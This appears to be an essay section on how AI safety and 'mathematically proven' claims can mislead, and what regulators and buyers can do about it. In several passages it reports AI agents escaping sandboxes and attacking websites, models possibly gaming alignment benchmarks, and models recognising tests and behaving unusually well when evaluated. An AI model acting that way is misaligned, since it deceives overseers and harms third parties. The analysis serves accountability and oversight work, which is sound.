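Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied one way a safety claim can mislead without anyone lying. A company trains a larger AI model, which scores higher on a "safety" benchmark only because it is more capable overall, and the company announces progress on safety. To find out which benchmarks allow this, they combined each of 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into a single capability score. They used the first principal component, which weights the tests to capture as much of the difference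 between models as possible. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the models' test results.

They then ranked the AI models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. Without ties, the measure, Spearman's correlation, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of AI models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, or 100 percent. If five AI models have the same order on both lists except that the top two change places, the result is 1 − 12/120, or 90 percent.

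Scores on MT-Bench, which measures how well an AI model's replies match human preferences, had a 78.7 percent correlation with capability. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, the correlation was 62.1 percent. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40 percent as low. Developers could therefore raise their scores on these "alignment" tests mostly by spending more on training.

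The improvement may still be valuable, since a more capable AI model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. A low correlation with capability also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. They found that many safety benchmarks closely follow capability but others don't, and that it is hard to predict which. The AI models they tested ranged from tiny to fairly large, so even where the correlation is high, two equally capable products could differ a lot in safety. A buyer should therefore ask how a product's safety score compares with those of equally capable rivals.

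The study is now mainly of historical interest. Few people in 2026 would cite a vote on chatbot replies as proof of safety, and the debate has moved on to whether AI models have learned only to do well on the tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game alignment benchmarks. If so, a score could be independent of capability, as Ren and colleagues wanted, and still be misleading.

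### A true proof about the wrong thing

A company can also mislead people about safety with a valid theorem. It could prove that programs in its sandbox can't reach files outside it, then advertise "AI with mathematically proven safety". The theorem is about the sandbox, but most readers would think it is about the AI model. This advertisement is invented, but Theorem's sandbox proof is a real proof of this kind.

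To see how much such a theorem contributes, a reader can list the ways the AI model might do harm and cross out those the theorem excludes. For example, Mowshowitz lists Anthropic's eight catastrophic pathways. A perfect sandbox would help against two of them: an AI model copying itself out of the company's systems, and one running without permission inside them. The sandbox would do little about the other six, in which the model does harm through the work it delivers, such as by putting backdoors in code or deliberately doing poor safety research.

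Even for the two pathways that the sandbox addresses, the theorem assumes that staff have set up the sandbox correctly. A proof about the sandbox's code would still be valid if they hadn't. Mowshowitz writes that in one of Anthropic's evaluations, AI models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

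### The case for rewarding imperfect disclosure

Outsiders know about many of these failures only because Anthropic published them. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the risk reports at first but decided he had been wrong, because the company was revealing alarming facts it didn't have to disclose. In August, for example, it described agents with access to sensitive resources that nobody was monitoring, and a production training run that had trained directly on misaligned behaviour. If journalists treat each admission as a scandal and ignore companies that admit nothing, companies have good reason to publish less.

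Disclosure also has a commercial cost, since details about training and monitoring can help competitors. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Amodei made a broader argument, listing measures that had cost the company money, including strict filters against biological weapons, a delay in releasing Mythos and its extensive reports. Calvin's own list included a revision of Anthropic's safety policy that dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended that change as necessary for flexibility.

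An expensive precaution is decent evidence that a company takes safety seriously, but much weaker evidence that the AI model is safe, because a company can spend a great deal on safeguards that don't work. It is probably fairest to give a company credit for reporting a fault, and to criticise it when it concludes more than its evidence supports.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment part of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and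 weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic could truthfully advertise that outside experts thought its AI models posed little risk. A customer would probably conclude that the company had made the models trustworthy, but the reviewers did not find that. They thought the risk was low because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that argument may fail for the next model. Good evidence of alignment, or of safeguards that work against a more capable model, would support a low-risk conclusion for longer.

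METR (2025) agreed with the pilot report partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited capabilities. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that its AI models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It relied instead on later signs that the AI couldn't do the work, including METR's own tests. METR may therefore agree with a company's conclusion even when it finds the company's argument poor.

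### Who could inspect what

In October METR published a review of the August report's section on automated research, and in November it published a broader assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It worked under very different conditions each time.

| | October: misalignment | November: automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence METR used | Anthropic's internal version of the risk report | The private report and extensive other non-public data |
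| Anthropic's rights over the text | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
| Redactions | None | In the broader assessment, most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Conclusion on risk | Probably low, mainly because of limited capabilities | Low, but the AI models may have crossed an early-warning threshold |

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They couldn't investigate incidents that Anthropic had left out of its report, so the absence of redactions is less reassuring than it sounds. They did see examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

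The November conclusions rest on much more evidence, but outsiders can check less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, and arguably good for safety too. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. METR was at least able to disclose that the redactions were important. Its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, said that it had left out no other redacted information important to its conclusions, except where noted.

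Cotra, who works at METR, thinks reviewers should publish enough evidence for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. This would also let outsiders judge the reviewers and make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. She accepts that trade secrets make complete openness impossible. But she thinks companies' current statements about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove.

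In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to dismiss its findings, since it has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic, the company that gives it access.

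Staff have better access than any reviewer, so a resignation can be informative. Digital Market Reports wrote in October 2026 that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson's departure is a reason to examine OpenAI's reports more closely, but his complaint about culture doesn't identify a false statement in any of them.

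### Was the threshold fixed in advance?

A company that waits for its results before deciding what counts as dangerous can nearly always find a definition that it passes. Anthropic had published a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes the threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress from its rate before AI began to help. In August, Anthropic said it had not reached this point but was less confident than before.

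METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration and that its July AI models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR's broader assessment estimated that by October, Anthropic's AI models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days after METR published these findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on expected progress rather than on observations of current AI models.

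The published threshold was useful because it gave METR a definite statement to dispute. But Anthropic had changed the wording since its previous risk report. Mowshowitz finds the new version acceptable, though harder to understand. He worries more about the revised threshold for biological weapons, which covers only whether AI can substitute for scarce human expertise and so leaves out other ways AI might help. He expects any leading company that crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. A reader should therefore compare the wording in force when testing began with the wording in the final report.

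### What result would have changed the conclusion?

A safety argument needs some possible result that would count against it, just as a proof assistant can reject a proof. Companies don't always specify such a result.

Anthropic's February conclusion about the risks from automated R&D depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its AI models already scored near the top of most of its tests of independent work. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because it was so small and its answer options so coarse. The review also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". If the survey provided so little evidence, different answers shouldn't have changed the conclusion much either.

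The hacking incidents raise a similar problem. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic told Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later retreated from that statement, and Amodei agrees that it could have handled the matter better. Misconfiguration explains how the AI models reached the internet, but not why they attacked strangers once there. If Anthropic doesn't count such an attack as evidence of misalignment, it should say what it would count.

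However, Anthropic did raise its risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August because of recent security incidents, according to SiliconANGLE. This is some evidence that bad news can affect the conclusion, but it doesn't show how much worse the news would have to be for a rating of "high".

### Does the AI model recognise tests?

An AI model can sometimes tell whether it is in a test. METR (2026) argued in March that a model that suspects a test may behave unusually well, and this was its main disagreement with Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic lists the same problem among the limitations of its August report.

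The problem of models recognizing tests has become harder to ignore. By April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned, unprompted, that it was being tested in 21.7 percent of runs, the highest rate the institute had found up to then. In December, the institute's "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but the second is high enough to be a problem by itself.

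By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 independent tests without bad behaviour would normally put an upper limit of about 0.1 percent on its rate. But if the AI model recognises 96 percent of them as tests, and would behave well in those however it usually behaves, only the other 120 provide any information. The limit then rises to 3/120, or 2.5 percent. Even this may be too low, because the tests that the model fails to recognise may be unusual in other ways.

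An AI model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently, so the 96 percent figure doesn't mean that 96 percent of tests are worthless. A developer can measure the effect of suspicion by making the same scenario more or less realistic and comparing the results. It can also study the model's ordinary work inside the company, which the model has less reason to take for a test. Mowshowitz thinks such trials are valuable if the company monitors them properly. Anthropic went a long time without noticing that its AI models had internet access, which is a good reason to ask how much of the record anyone reads.

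## What can regulators and courts do about misleading claims?

Regulators can use existing laws on misleading advertising and securities fraud to act against a company that exaggerates a proof. Newer laws in California and New York also cover some statements by the largest AI developers. So far, regulators have mostly pursued inflated accuracy figures and false claims about what a product does, which are easier to disprove than a claim about a theorem.

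### What an American advertiser must be able to show

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive advertising. Its main tool is the requirement that advertisers substantiate their factual claims. Under an FTC (1984) policy statement, they must have a "reasonable basis" for every objective claim before the advertisement runs. A company without one breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true, although the FTC may then decide that a lawsuit isn't worthwhile.

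The amount of evidence a company needs depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of producing the evidence, and how much evidence experts consider reasonable. AI has made proofs much cheaper to produce, so a regulator could fairly expect more evidence from a company selling "verified" software now than from one selling it ten years ago.

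Advertisements that mention their own evidence face a stricter rule. If a company writes "tests prove", the FTC expects it to have at least the support it advertises. In 2015, a federal appeals court applied this rule to POM Wonderful, which had advertised pomegranate juice as clinically proven to help against diseases. The court held that a company that calls an effect "proven" needs evidence that would satisfy the relevant scientific community. Applying this standard to "mathematically proven" is a small extrapolation from a case about health. The relevant community would presumably be mathematicians and verification engineers, who would expect an exact theorem, a complete proof and a list of assumptions.

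Suppose a company advertises a payment app as "mathematically proven secure" and has a Lean proof that the app's encryption library never writes outside its own memory. The proof is real, but most customers would take the phrase to mean that thieves can't get at their money. Advertisers are responsible for what their advertisements reasonably imply, so the company would need much broader evidence or a much narrower claim. The FTC considers only reasonable interpretations, so the claim wouldn't have to cover errors caused by cosmic rays, which hardly anyone would expect it to. But customers could reasonably expect it to cover the login screen. An industry group's seal of approval wouldn't automatically protect the company.

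A staged demonstration can also be deceptive. Preston's *Description and Analysis of FTC Order Provisions* discusses demonstrated proof separately from proof that an advertisement only cites. The best-known example is a television commercial in which Colgate-Palmolive's shaving cream seemed to soften sandpaper enough to shave it. The commercial actually used plexiglass covered in sand. The Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that this was deceptive even if the cream could do the same to real sandpaper. A video in which Lean accepts a toy theorem while a narrator describes the whole product might raise the same problem.

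### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The two figures are the same, so a hospital would need definitions of "critical" and "severe" to tell whether the second claim adds anything to the first.

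A severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 is very hard to substantiate. By the 3/*n* rule, someone would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe errors to be 95 percent confident of it. At five minutes per summary, that is 25,000 hours of work. Automatic checks could reduce the labour, but Pieces would then need evidence that those checks catch severe errors. Even if the advertised rate was right, there could be up to 54 severe errors in the 5.4 million summaries the company had recently announced.

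The Texas Attorney General's Office said at least four major hospitals in the state were sending patient data to Pieces. It investigated the figures and found them "likely inaccurate", and the two sides settled in September 2024. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that, under the settlement, Pieces must either disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, and must not make unsubstantiated claims about its accuracy or testing.

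Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces paid nothing in the settlement, denied any wrongdoing and maintained that its error rate was accurate. The company told HIPAA Journal that the agreement lasts five years and that the state can end it after one. No court examined the figures, so the settlement didn't establish the true rate. It was still a sensible outcome for hospitals, because a buyer who knows what counts as a "severe" error can run its own test.

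### Accuracy claims before the FTC

The FTC has brought similar cases against sellers of AI products. All three companies in the table settled.

| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv (2024) | Its AI scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings | The claims were false or unsupported; a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing | Ban on unsupported claims; some schools could cancel their contracts |
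| IntelliVision (2024) | Its facial recognition has no racial or gender bias and learned from millions of faces | It had no adequate evidence about bias, and the images came from about 100,000 people | Ban on such claims without reliable testing |
| Workado (2025) | Its detector spots AI-written text with 98 percent accuracy | An independent test on general text found 53 percent | Ban on accuracy claims without reliable evidence; notice to customers |

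The Workado case most closely resembles a claim of proof with hidden assumptions. According to the FTC, the company advertised its detector for all sorts of writing, but the AI model behind it worked well only on academic text. An accuracy figure that held for one kind of text was misleading for customers who used the detector on another. A theorem about inputs under 64 MB could mislead in the same way if the advertisement left out the size limit.

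The FTC has kept pursuing false claims under the Trump administration, as in the Workado case, but it has become less willing to restrict AI tools over how customers might use them. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake product reviews, saying the order burdened AI innovation. This change has little bearing on claims of proof, because the Rytr case concerned the tool's output, not the accuracy of Rytr's advertising.

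These penalties are a weak deterrent. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive advertisement, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of recovering customers' money in court. It can, however, seek more than $50,000 per violation from a company that breaks an existing order. A start-up that exaggerates a proof therefore risks bad publicity, legal costs and years of supervision, but often not a fine.

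### What companies tell investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the rules on statements to investors. In March 2024 it announced its first settlements over "AI washing", or false claims about a company's use of AI. Delphia, an investment adviser, paid $225,000 after falsely saying that it fed clients' data into its investment algorithms. Global Predictions paid $175,000 after falsely calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Investment advisers must also be able to substantiate factual claims in their advertisements if the SEC asks.

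In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold an AI system for drive-through orders. Presto had said the system eliminated human order-taking, although people had to help with most orders. Presto paid no fine, partly because of its poor finances. Three months later the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. He had raised more than $42 million by describing the app's purchases as automated, while workers overseas allegedly completed them by hand.

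None of these cases depended on a subtle question about evidence. For example, somebody could count the orders that people handled. To bring a similar case about a proof, the SEC would have to show that the theorem didn't support what the company told investors, and that the difference mattered to them.

The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public, which it must register, usually on a form called an S-1. If the form contains a materially false or misleading statement, investors can sue the company without proving intent to deceive. Federal law protects many forecasts from such lawsuits, but not those made in an initial public offering. Anthropic disclosed in its amended S-1 of November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. That statement therefore carries more legal risk than it would in a blog post.

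A statement of belief is harder to challenge in court than a statement of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false just because it proves wrong. But it can still mislead if the company omits facts that a reasonable investor would expect to hear about the basis for the opinion. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, "we believe our AI models pose little risk" could mislead investors if nobody had tested the models, or if the company's own testers had concluded the opposite.

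Warnings can mislead too. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had warned of security problems that might arise but hadn't disclosed one it had already found. An AI company may face the same argument if some of its agents have already escaped its controls and it warns only that they "could".

### California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophe

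California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) bars developers of "frontier models" from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Frontier models are AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The law counts a single incident as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and if it involves an AI model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without human oversight or escaping control.

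Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and may not mislead the public about whether they are following it. They can redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

The ban would apply to a developer that falsely advertised "a mathematical proof that our AI model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon". It wouldn't cover an exaggerated claim about a verified encryption library or about a chatbot's 99 percent accuracy on mortgage questions, unless the claim also concerned a catastrophe.

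A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity isn't enough if the evidence was obviously poor. Legislators added this exemption late, according to a California Assembly analysis, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, and it applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. For the smallest of those, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A smaller frontier developer that misleads the public breaks the law but doesn't face this penalty.

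The first prominent complaint came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and its safety framework required special safeguards for models with that rating. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed this model couldn't, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

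The good-faith exemption might protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but it covers only statements, so it wouldn't excuse a failure to follow the framework. However, the company writes the framework itself and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan that the law requires little more than adopting a voluntary safety plan and being honest about it. A vague plan is also safer for a company than a precise one, because it's hard to show that the company broke it.

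*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, points out that SB 53 has no mechanism for verifying that companies keep their commitments. The state therefore depends on whistleblowers, whom the law protects, and on outsiders who compare published documents.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the attack, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). For example, the law requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. By August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI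 asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California sued OpenAI in November, partly over misleading claims. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its AI models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes, but that it missed or ignored signs of escape for weeks. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

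*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. This reply doesn't address whether the company's assurances were true, though its objection to the state's choice of defendant may be fair. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The Florida Attorney General's Office had brought a separate suit in June, alleging that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe.

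California's older unfair competition law could cost a company more than SB 53. It allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation. On that basis, a company whose misleading statement reached 1,000 people could face penalties of up to $2.5 million.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The largest developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The state's attorney general can sue over false statements and seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026),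 a comparison of the three states.

Higher penalties for repeat violations make sense because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could treat a single $1 million fine as a minor expense. But like California's law, the RAISE Act addresses severe risks from the most powerful AI models and would rarely apply to a small company that sells verified code.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions for use. High-risk systems include many that help to select job applicants or decide who gets a loan, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. A provider that ignores the duty can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (For small companies, the lower figure is the limit.)

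This duty would have applied to many systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed it. It now starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act also leaves providers some choice of metric, so a company with a product like Amazon's answer checker could declare the product's high soundness and leave out its low recall.

The law on unfair commercial practices already applies to AI. It forbids traders from deceiving the average consumer in a way likely to affect a purchase. It covers literally true statements if their overall presentation misleads, so regulators can use it against a misleading advertisement that cites a valid theorem. It also covers the omission of important information, such as a condition the guarantee depends on.

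European courts and authorities can require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. A judge assessing the claim "mathematically proven" could therefore ask the company for the theorem. In California, prosecutors can also demand evidence for an advertising claim. But a private customer who sues generally has to prove that the claim is false, which is hard to do if the company keeps the proof files secret.

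The consumer law doesn't protect businesses, which buy most verified software. A separate EU directive on misleading advertising protects them and gives courts a similar power to demand evidence.

### Where the law is weak

Courts generally don't punish vague praise, which American lawyers call puffery. "The world's most trustworthy AI" is puffery, because nobody could measure whether it is true. "Proved in Lean to return the correct tax" is a factual claim. "Verified AI" is somewhere in between, and because companies use it in several senses, a regulator may first have to survey customers to find out what they think it means. A company takes on more legal risk by making a precise claim than a grand but empty one, even though buyers need precise claims.

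The law often covers claims that are true only under hidden assumptions, since a half-truth can be deceptive, but somebody has to find the assumption. An investigator who reruns a proof and sees the proof checker accept it might close the case without noticing that the theorem assumes a single thread or leaves out key generation. A company can also argue that its promise was narrower than it sounded, as LexisNexis did when it said that "hallucination-free" referred only to linked citations. Technical documentation helps a company's defence if the buyers were engineers who would have read it, but a caveat in a code repository is unlikely to correct a headline aimed at the general public.

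Few lawyers can read a Lean theorem, so regulators need technical staff or outside experts. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that California's Attorney General has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Experts also need access to evidence. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Even skilled staff can't find out from such material which safeguards failed.

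There is also little precedent on what counts as a formal proof, since the VIPER lawsuit never reached a hearing.

Competitors could also challenge some misleading claims, because a federal law called the Lanham Act lets American companies sue rivals for false advertising. In 1992 a federal appeals court considered Quaker State's claim that tests proved its motor oil protected engines better than other leading brands. Castrol, a competitor, won an order against the advertisement by showing that the tests didn't establish this. It didn't have to prove that Quaker State's oil was worse. A verification company's engineers would already know how to read the theorem behind a rival's "mathematically proven" product, so the company could try the same argument.

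## What should a buyer, regulator or journalist ask for?

Few buyers employ an engineer who can read a vendor's theorem, but anyone can ask the vendor to fill in a one-page questionnaire. A vendor that has really proved something should be able to complete it in an afternoon, because it had to settle most of the answers to finish the proof.

Keles would replace the phrase "formally verified software" with claims that name each verified property and the object it applies to. Keles also wants each claim to list what the company left unproved and what it took on trust. The claim sheet below turns this into ten fields.

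### The claim sheet

| Field | What the vendor should write | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact property | The theorem in one plain sentence, beside its formal statement | Sinks the claim |
| Object and version | The exact file or source revision, and how it relates to the product on sale | Sinks the claim |
| Inputs covered | Limits on size, format, settings or number of users | Narrows most claims, but sinks a security claim, because attackers choose their own inputs |
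| Model | How the code and its surroundings became mathematics, and who or what translated them | Narrows the claim to the mathematical description |
| Assumptions | Every axiom, and every condition on hardware, other software and people | Narrows the claim to "true if some unlisted conditions hold" |
| Checker | Its name and version, and any second checker that accepted the proof | Sinks the claim |
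| Specification | Who wrote it, who reviewed it, and whether either was an AI model | Narrows the claim to "meets a specification" |
| Outside the boundary | The parts of the product that the proof leaves out | Narrows the claim to the named object |
| Artifacts | The files an outsider can inspect, and on what terms | Sinks the claim if no outsider can see them on any terms |
| Changes | What triggers a new proof, and what customers hear if it fails | Narrows the claim to the version proved |

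A sunk claim may still be true, but readers should treat it as unproven. A narrowed claim is still a claim of proof, but it covers less than the advertisement suggests.

The artifacts are the most valuable field, because an expert who has the files can work out most of the others. For example, the expert can find the limits on inputs in the theorem's conditions and use the checker to list the axioms. The buyer still has to ask whether anyone competent reviewed the specification and what the vendor will do after the next update, because the files won't show either.

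A single sheet can't cover the whole of some products. Keles compares software to a car, with the database as the engine and the user interface as the seat. Engineers can define fairly exactly how a database should behave, but they have no formula for a good user interface, just as they have none for a comfortable seat. The vendor of a complete app will therefore need separate sheets for the parts it has verified.

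### What existing certification schemes require

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, already uses something like a claim sheet. The vendor writes a "security target" that identifies the product version, the threats and the assumptions, and a licensed laboratory evaluates the product against it. The evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, measure how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure it is. Windows 2000 was certified at EAL4 in 2002, but against requirements that assumed well-managed machines and users who weren't hostile. A buyer who knew only the level would have learned very little about how well Windows could resist attackers on the internet.

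EAL7 requires a formal model of the security policy and a proof that connects the formal specification to the high-level design. It doesn't require a proof about the code, so seL4's proof goes further in that respect. But EAL7 also requires independent testing and expert attempts to break in, and a proof can't replace either.

A more useful idea for AI companies comes from aviation, where DO-333, a supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, lets developers use proofs "for credit", meaning in place of some other evidence that certifiers would require. Joyce's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* describes the principle that the formal approach must be "at least as good as" the conventional one. Developers earn credit one objective at a time. A proof that the source code meets its detailed requirements can replace certain tests of those requirements, but no other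 evidence.

Military Embedded Systems describes how proofs can replace some tests in SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs, and gives two conditions. Developers who drop tests must show in another way that they have covered everything the tests would have covered, which includes looking for code that does something nobody asked for. They must also show that the compiled program keeps the properties they proved about the source code. They still have to run tests on the real hardware.

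Similarly, a buyer of AI-verified software might be able to use a proof of memory safety to justify cutting back the tests that look for memory errors, but not the tests that check the software's speed or whether it totals invoices correctly.

### The status file that said "yes"

A completed sheet is still only the vendor's description of its work, and it can be wrong. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) gives an example from Cryspen's library libcrux, which has a file listing the verification status of each module. For the module that packs numbers into bytes, the file listed "yes" for all three kinds of check, including correctness. But a comment at the top of the module's own code gave its status as "Lax", which means that the tools skip the actual proofs. The build settings also classed the module as slow and by default accepted its proofs unchecked.

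One of those proofs was of a false statement, that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, fit in a single bit. A developer had apparently copied the line from a similar proof and not changed the 1 to a 12. Symbolic Software searched the code repository and found no automated run that turned on the slow checks. Yet Bhargavan had written that every change must pass verification of all the code before Cryspen accepts it. If the search was right, this wasn't true of that module.

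Kobeissi's review method is designed to find such gaps using only text searches and standard command-line tools. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, the reviewer looks for code and modules that the build excludes from checking, compares the specification with the published standard, confirms that the proofs reach the solver, and compares the marketing with the build settings.

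He also proposes that vendors publish a machine-readable list of which modules, properties and platforms have completed proofs, rerun every proof after every change, and state limits as prominently as capabilities. The list is the best of these ideas if the build generates it, because then nobody can forget to update it. A buyer who can ask for only one artifact besides the theorem should ask for the log of the latest full proof run.

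An honest claim can still be too vague to assess. Symbolic Software suggests that Cryspen could have written, "We have verified portions of our Rust code against certain properties", followed by a list of what else users depend on. That is more modest than "formally verified", but it names neither the portions nor the properties, so it would leave the first two fields of the sheet blank. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) is more specific. It reports full functional verification of a library's portable version and excludes the faster versions that use special processor instructions.

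### Logical Intelligence's "100% accuracy"

Logical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, makes an AI agent called Aleph. In the blog post introducing it, the company wrote that Aleph provides "mathematical guarantees for code correctness" and can generate proofs tens of thousands of lines long "with 100% accuracy".

As worded, the 100 percent describes the proofs, not how often Aleph finds one. Any company that keeps only the proofs Lean accepts could advertise the same figure. In May 2026, Logical Intelligence (2026) reported that Aleph had succeeded on 94 percent of VeriSoftBench, a set of software verification tasks.

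A claim of 100% sounds more impressive the more directly it refers to code. Logical Intelligence's *AI formal verification*, a product page, offers proof "with 100% certainty, that no bugs of the same kind exist in your code". Pebblebed's *Logical Intelligence*, an investor's profile, describes Aleph as converting code into proofs "that can be verified to 100% accuracy". A hurried reader could easily take either phrase to mean that the code has no bugs.

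Logical Intelligence's *Automatic Formal Verification for Code Generation* correctly notes that a proof connects code to a formal specification, "but not necessarily to original human intent". The sheet below uses only public material and treats the statement as a claim about a customer's code.

| Field | What is public | Status |
|---|---|---|
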